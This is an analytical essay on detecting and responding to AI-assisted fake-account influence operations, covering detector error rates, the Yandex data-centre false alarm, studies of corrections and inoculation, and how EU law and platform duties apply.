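Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10,000 are fake. A coordination detector catches 80 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine accounts. These rates are invented, but they are better than some of the measured ones. The detector flags 8,000 fake accounts and 19,800 genuine ones, so only 29 per cent of its alarms are correct. Most are false because genuine accounts outnumber fakes 99 to 1.

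If 10,000 of a million accounts are fake, a detector for identity language that catches 80 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine accounts will flag 8,000 fake accounts and 99,000 genuine ones. Only about 7 per cent of the accounts it flags are fake.

If the two detectors' errors are independent, requiring an account to fail both tests makes 76 per cent of alarms correct. Both detectors flag 64 per cent of the fakes (80 per cent of 80 per cent) and 0.2 per cent of the genuine accounts (10 per cent of 2 per cent), which gives 6,400 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. The same answer comes from starting with the odds that an account is fake, which are 1 to 99 before any test. Fakes are 40 times as likely as genuine accounts to fail the coordination test (80 per cent against 2) and eight times as likely to fail the identity test (80 per cent against 10), so failing both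 raises the odds to 320 to 99.

The factor of eight applies only if genuine accounts that fail the coordination test use identity language no more than other genuine accounts do. They probably use it more, because many of those 19,800 accounts will belong to union branches, churches, football supporters and protest groups, who coordinate because they share an identity and often write about it. Van Zomeren and colleagues found this link between identity and collective action. The table shows how the combined test performs if more of these accounts fail both parts.

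| Test | Fakes flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| Identity language | 8,000 | 99,000 | 7% |
| Both, with independent errors | 6,400 | 1,980 | 76% |
| Both, if half of the coordinated genuine accounts use identity language | 6,400 | 9,900 | 39% |
| Both, if all of them do | 6,400 | 19,800 | 24% |

In the last row, the combined test is worse than the coordination detector alone because it flags the same genuine accounts and misses more of the fakes. The two tests' errors may also be linked among the fakes. Both tests might flag clumsy accounts, in which case the combination would catch more than 64 per cent of the fakes. But if an operator uses some accounts to write emotional posts and others only to pass them on, fewer accounts will be flagged by both tests, and the share caught could fall to 60 per cent.

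The result also depends on how common fake accounts are. Two studies that Malkamäki and colleagues cite estimated that between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent of Twitter accounts had AI-generated profile pictures. Many fake accounts use other pictures, so the share of fakes is probably higher. But if only 1 account in 2,000 (0.05 per cent) were fake, the coordination detector would be right about 2 per cent of the time when it flagged an account.

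A better second test would flag real activists no more often than other genuine users. It might look for accounts that have changed their name, language and supposed home town. Suppose it caught half of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine accounts, activists or not. Combined with the coordination detector, it would flag 4,000 fakes and 198 genuine accounts, so 95 per cent of the flagged accounts would be fake. The two together would miss six fakes in ten, and they would not catch new accounts with consistent invented lives. The second test would also have to ignore political language, which misled X-Troll.

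### What should start an inquiry

Given these sums, unusual coordination is a good reason to start an inquiry, especially when several accounts also show signs of a false identity, such as a recycled history. Investigators can then judge the accounts as a group. Two neighbours may both join Facebook in March and share the same obscure blog post, but it would be odd if forty did, and odder still if none of them had a friend in the town before March.

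A coherent pattern of messages can justify an inquiry, but it does not prove that there is an operation, because real movements can also produce similar messages at similar times. Scala suggests that analysts first compare a suspicious pattern with innocent explanations, such as ordinary debate, activism, a reaction to the news, or a platform's own ranking of posts, before they treat the accounts as a possible operation. They should then keep revising that judgement.

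Identity language, fear speech, calls to action and BEND labels should not start an inquiry by themselves, because they are normal in politics and the software that finds them makes many mistakes. They are more useful for working out what a suspected network is trying to do and how soon investigators need to act. Scala recommends assessing confidence that an operation exists separately from the harm it could do. Language about action mainly affects the assessment of harm. If forty accounts already under suspicion stop posting memories and start naming a time and place, investigators should hurry, even though the evidence that the accounts are fake is only slightly better. A residents' group that is furious, talks constantly about factory families and is open about who runs it gives them no reason to investigate, even if the software gives its posts high scores for this kind of language.

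This approach would miss some operations. The eleven fake members of Ruth's chat never shared a link and posted where nobody outside the chat could see them, so software that compares public posts would not find them. Ruth might find them herself if she suggested meeting for coffee before Saturday and all eleven had an excuse.

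## How can defenders respond without suppressing real movements?

Suppose the factory town also has a genuine campaign, run by former workers who post under their own names. They write that they are furious, call themselves the factory families, and tell everyone to be at the gates on Saturday. The operator's accounts write the same things. If a platform removed posts for expressing anger, appealing to a shared identity or calling on people to gather, it would silence the campaign along with the operation. It might hurt the campaign more, because an operator can have a language model rewrite forty accounts' posts in a minute, while the former workers would have to leave out their anger, their shared identity and their call to gather.

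Defenders therefore need to counter the invented neighbours and the false picture they create of the town, while leaving real residents free to be angry and to march.

### When the state does the detecting

Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025), in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, examined proposals for governments and armed forces to use AI against influence operations. Some would only monitor content, such as a design for NATO that would scan text, images and video across many platforms for suspicious patterns and trace where they came from. Others would answer false stories automatically or rank them lower in people's feeds. The most invasive proposal would, as a last resort, remove messages and ban or punish their authors.

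Even a system that only monitors posts affects people's privacy. To tell an adversary's accounts from everyone else's, it has to learn from data about everyone else, so it would process the posts of former workers unconnected to the operation. It also affects free expression, because officials who receive a warning from software tend to trust it and feel pressure to act. Detectors often flag people who organise together, so a police commander who gets a list of "coordinated accounts" on Friday might treat Saturday's march as a foreign plot even if the list is mostly union members. Some residents will also say less if they know the state is watching for hostile messages.

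European human rights law limits how a state may act on a warning about an influence operation. The European Court of Human Rights protects statements that "shock, offend or disturb", and a state may not restrict a statement just because it is untrue. It needs a further ground, such as protecting national security or someone's reputation. The case for restricting an accurate post is therefore even weaker.

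Lahmann and colleagues also doubt that governments can show enough harm to justify these systems. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which the opposition politician Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud. Many journalists thought it decided the result, but Russia had been trying to influence Slovaks for years and only 18 per cent of them trusted their government, so the audience was already receptive. Foreign operators also often amplify domestic stories, so it is hard to restrict the foreign version without restricting the domestic one.

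Earlier scepticism about persuasion now looks too strong, because most of the large experiments in which chatbots changed opinions or won signatures came out later. But those experiments do not show that a covert operation changed an election. A government that wanted to restrict speech on that ground would need evidence about the specific operation.

The Leiden team leaves some room for state action. EU law has a precautionary principle, which allows governments to act on a serious risk before scientists have settled how large it is. Lahmann and colleagues would accept AI-assisted intervention if legislation allowed only proportionate measures and an authority had first declared a crisis, meaning "extraordinary circumstances" that seriously threaten public security or health. They take this test from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. A dispute over a furniture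 factory would not meet it. In ordinary times they would rely on the platforms' own legal duties, which leaves much of the work to companies that can rewrite their rules, as Meta did when it dropped deception about popularity from its policy.

### A false alarm about Russian bots

An accusation that a movement is fake can be wrong, and it can spread as fast as an influence operation's own posts. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. Within a day of the third strike, people on X claimed that the attacks had switched off Russian-run accounts, and that supporters of Germany's far-right party AfD, the British party Reform UK and Donald Trump had suddenly gone quiet. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views.

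Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced most of the excitement to one chart from the internet company Cloudflare. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. The chart was genuine, but it did not count social media accounts, and most of the traffic came from Yandex's crawler, the software that reads web pages for its search engine. One version of the chart, which 674,000 people viewed, had a Reform UK logo beside it and a claim that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about Reform UK.

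Graphika then counted posts in the communities that had supposedly fallen silent. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 per cent fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a chart in which AfD activity fell by 30 and then 56 per cent, adding that this would be telling if confirmed. The chart named no platform or source, but the newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day.

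These counts rule out a mass disappearance. They could not reveal the loss of a dozen Russian accounts among a thousand, so they do not show that the communities had no Russian accounts. Other monitors mostly agreed with Graphika. *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that the company LetsData had found no change in the networks' usual weekly pattern. *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026) argued that the viral charts were misleading but that the strikes might still have consequences. A month later, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reported that a Ukrainian study had found indirect signs of a partial dip. Graphika also saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities. The strikes may have had some effect, but they did not cause the mass disappearance that millions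 of people read about.

By then Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had repeated the claim (RFE/RL, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*), and Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers*). The claim also led people to believe, falsely, that many members of a rival group did not exist. Someone who thinks AfD's supporters are Russian bots has little reason to argue with them or ask what they want. Much of the apparent confirmation came from people who felt that social media had become more pleasant (DiResta, 2026, *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*). The same thing could happen in the factory town. If the council announced that the anger came from abroad when 300 residents were in fact angry, it would insult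 them and give them a new grievance.

### What each response repairs

Defenders have several other tools, which repair different parts of the damage and affect a genuine campaign in different ways.

| Response | What it repairs | Effect on a genuine campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or label fake accounts | The supply of invented neighbours | None, unless the platform mistakes members for fakes |
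| Verify that accounts belong to people | Readers' ability to count heads | Shuts out members who cannot or dare not verify |
| Correct beliefs about what others think | The false picture of the town | Hurts it if people overestimated its support, helps it if they underestimated |
| Teach people to spot emotional manipulation | Readers' reactions to emotive posts | May make honest grief look suspicious |
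| Encourage community counter-messages | The lack of another story to join | Gives it competition |

Removing the accounts deals most directly with the deception, because a platform can judge who runs them without judging what they post. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes how companies used to investigate networks, take them down and often release the data to independent researchers, who could check the findings. Critics then recast the work as "censorship".

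Removing the accounts stops them from posting, but it is much less clear whether it repairs what residents believe about each other. In the simulation by Ha and colleagues, trolls changed what a community discussed even after they had left, and in the factory town real people might have taken up the accounts' opinions by the time they were removed. If the platform labeled the accounts instead of deleting them, Ruth could scroll back through the chat and see which messages came from people who did not exist. The main objection is that platforms make mistakes. Even a correct announcement can do damage if residents conclude that everyone who agreed with the fakes was fake too. A platform could reduce this risk by announcing, for example, that 40 of the accounts in the town's groups were fake and that it had found no sign of deception in the other 960.

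Verification would make it harder to invent the neighbours. A platform could check that each account belongs to a different living person without publishing anyone's name, so an operator who wanted forty neighbours would have to recruit forty people. There is little evidence about how this would affect a community's beliefs, and careless verification can make things worse. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because people could buy its blue "verified" tick without X meaningfully checking who they were. This was the first decision that a platform had broken the DSA, and *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) summarises the Act and its enforcement. Verification would also do nothing about cyborg propaganda, because real people post the AI's words. The most serious objection is that people who need to hide, such as a worker who still has a job with the council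 or a dissident under a repressive government, may not trust a promise that nobody will ever connect the account with their name.

### Correcting what people think others think

Because a fake crowd changes what people believe about a group, the most direct remedy would be to tell them what the group really thinks. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, using four studies with 4,741 people. They asked Democrats and Republicans how much the average supporter of the other party backed political violence, then compared the guesses with the other side's own answers. The guesses were 245 to 442 per cent too high.

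In two experiments, researchers showed randomly chosen participants the true figure next to their own guess. This reduced support for violence by 34 per cent in one experiment and willingness to take part in it by 44 per cent in the other. In the second experiment, support for violence was still lower about a month later. The correction worked best on people whose guesses had been least accurate, which suggests that the mistaken belief was partly responsible for their support for violence. But the researchers measured what people said, not whether anyone would have been violent, and one experiment included only strong partisans.

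Later work has been less encouraging. James Druckman, who had helped run the original studies, found in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (2023) that corrections had no effect when people also saw information that disputed the correction or told a conflicting story, as an operator would ensure they did. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, surveyed 9,810 people repeatedly and found that their beliefs about the other party varied so much that the effect of any correction would probably vanish within a month. They also judged the evidence from 67 earlier statistical tests to be weak. In their own experiments, with 2,846 people, corrections had no consistent effect on hostility or support for violence. However, these corrections addressed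 beliefs about the other party's membership, policies and respect for democracy, not its support for violence, so the results do not directly contradict those of Mernyk and colleagues.

All these studies concerned beliefs about opponents, whereas the forty accounts mislead residents about their own neighbours. The nearest evidence is a pilot experiment by You and Lee, which *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes. They told people that members of their own party felt less hostile to the other side than they had thought, and this reduced hostility and support for violence. The result fits the finding that people overestimate how outraged their own side is.

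In the factory town, an independent pollster could survey residents and publish the results. This response has the advantage of not favouring either side in advance. If only 12 per cent of residents are angry at the council, the survey shows that the forged crowd exaggerated the anger. If 70 per cent are, the former workers learn that they have far more support than they thought. The survey would lose this advantage if the council commissioned it and published the results only when they suited the council.

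### Teaching people to resist

Psychological inoculation shows people a weakened dose of a manipulative technique so that they will recognise it later, an approach that *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* compares to a vaccine. A Google campaign of this kind reached 21 million Germans. Surveys in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* found that 50-second videos about scapegoating, quoting out of context and discrediting people made viewers better at spotting these techniques and improved their decisions about what to share. The 20-second versions were much less effective.

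People who can spot a manipulation technique when a survey asks about it may still miss it while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated feed in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Across four experiments, 3,832 participants scrolled through part of the feed, watched either a 90-second video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one, and then kept scrolling. The first two experiments used real tweets, and the video made essentially no difference to what people liked or shared. The third used posts written by researchers to contain various kinds of manipulation, and the video again had no reliable effect. It reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only in the last experiment, where every post had been written to test emotional manipulation, and the effect was small.

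This method has a deeper problem when an operation tells no lies. The video teaches people to be wary of emotional language, which the former workers use sincerely. A resident who had learned that lesson would distrust the post about the Christmas lights whether it came from an operator or from a man who had worked there for thirty-one years. Residents would probably benefit more from learning how operators fake a crowd and how to check for it, for example by phoning one of the people who say they are coming.

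Counter-messages are based on the idea that defenders should appeal to feeling too. In *"Influence Operations" in the Philippines* (Fulcrum, 2023), the researcher Jason Cabañes describes how political campaigns there moved over three elections from blatant falsehoods to partisan stories, such as the myth that martial law under Ferdinand Marcos was a golden age. Cabañes and the historian Fernando Santiago found that these stories worked best when they drew on feelings and memories a community already shared, and they argue that counter-messages must do the same. The news site Rappler, for example, ran a contest for short creative videos about media literacy, and two academics set up a fund for storytelling projects about disinformation.

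Cabañes does not measure whether any of this changed what people believed or did. The main risk is that a government or wealthy donor pays for stories that look as if they came from the community, which would make the response an influence operation itself. So it matters that the storytellers are really from the community and say who is paying.

### Does EU law reach an operation that tells no lies?

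Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort the behaviour of a person *or a group of persons*. The ban does not require a false statement, so in principle it can cover accounts that deceive people by posing as neighbours, even if everything they write about the council is true.

Several further conditions narrow the ban. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The forged crowd arguably impairs Ruth's decision, because she is counting on neighbours who do not exist. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she would otherwise have stayed at home, and researchers have had the same difficulty with every operation since 2016. Her wasted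 afternoon and sore knee would hardly count as significant harm, although a riot would. The ban would not have covered the Internet Research Agency's staff, because they typed their posts by hand. A European fine would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, and the Act may not cover such a service at all, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

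The ban probably does not apply to campaigns that hide nothing, such as a party openly publishing stirring AI-made songs, unless a court finds the songs themselves manipulative. This gap also protects genuine movements, which use AI to write songs and slogans.

The Act's transparency rules help only a little. *European Digital Compliance* (2026), an update from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists new obligations of this kind among the developments of the third quarter of 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, but an operator who uses one to pose as a neighbour will not disclose this. The deepfake rules don't cover written posts by an invented person either. Bentzen (2025) explains in *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that the Act describes deepfakes as images or sound that resemble existing people,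 places or events.

The DSA goes further, because it puts duties on platforms instead of trying to catch operators. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that these include harm to political processes and elections. The platforms and search engines must also consider deliberate manipulation of their services, including inauthentic use, so the duty covers fake accounts even if they post only accurate news. Peers reports that in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services with these duties.

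The DSA does not require platforms to remove any particular network, and each platform writes its own risk assessment. The duties on public platforms also don't cover private messages among a fixed set of people, so they probably wouldn't apply to Ruth's chat with eleven invented friends. Extending the law to such chats would mean monitoring everyone else's private conversations.

### Who can check?

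Outsiders could refute the claims about Yandex within days because Graphika had already mapped the communities and could count their posts. Fewer researchers can do this now. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. Before the closure, a researcher who ran Hamilton, a dashboard of state-backed accounts, told the Columbia Journalism Review that he might have to shut the dashboard down because of it. The *Annual Report 2025-2026* from OSoMe, Indiana University's social media observatory, describes growing barriers to data, scarce funding and attacks on researchers for their work.

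Article 40 of the DSA was meant to give approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms. According to a summary of Annabell (2026), *Regulating a floating signifier*, the law never defines "data", and platforms have used this gap to offer aggregated, anonymised sets that they choose themselves. Aggregation is a particular problem here because a daily total of posts about the factory cannot show that forty accounts behaved alike. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), so the results should be visible in early 2027.

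### Decisions for people

Software can reasonably slow down an account that joins two hundred groups in an hour, because a real user loses little and can appeal. But a person should be accountable for decisions such as removing a network that includes real people, warning the public shortly before a vote, or calling a campaign foreign, since that label discredits everyone in it. The EU's Digital Services Act already supports this approach by requiring platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts and barring them from leaving complaints entirely to software.

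A platform or government that decides a group of accounts is part of an influence operation should publish how many accounts it examined, what linked them, which innocent explanations it considered and how confident it is. Some of the evidence should go only to approved researchers, because operators would learn something from it and the data will contain details about real residents. But if the platform or government publishes nothing, people have to trust its judgement about which accounts belong to their neighbours.

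Suppose a moderator finds, the night before an event, that thirty of the sixty names on its page are fake. The moderator could remove the fake names, leave the time and place unchanged, and tell the thirty real people what happened so they can decide whether they still want to go. Deleting the page would be quicker, but it would also cancel a plan those thirty people made.
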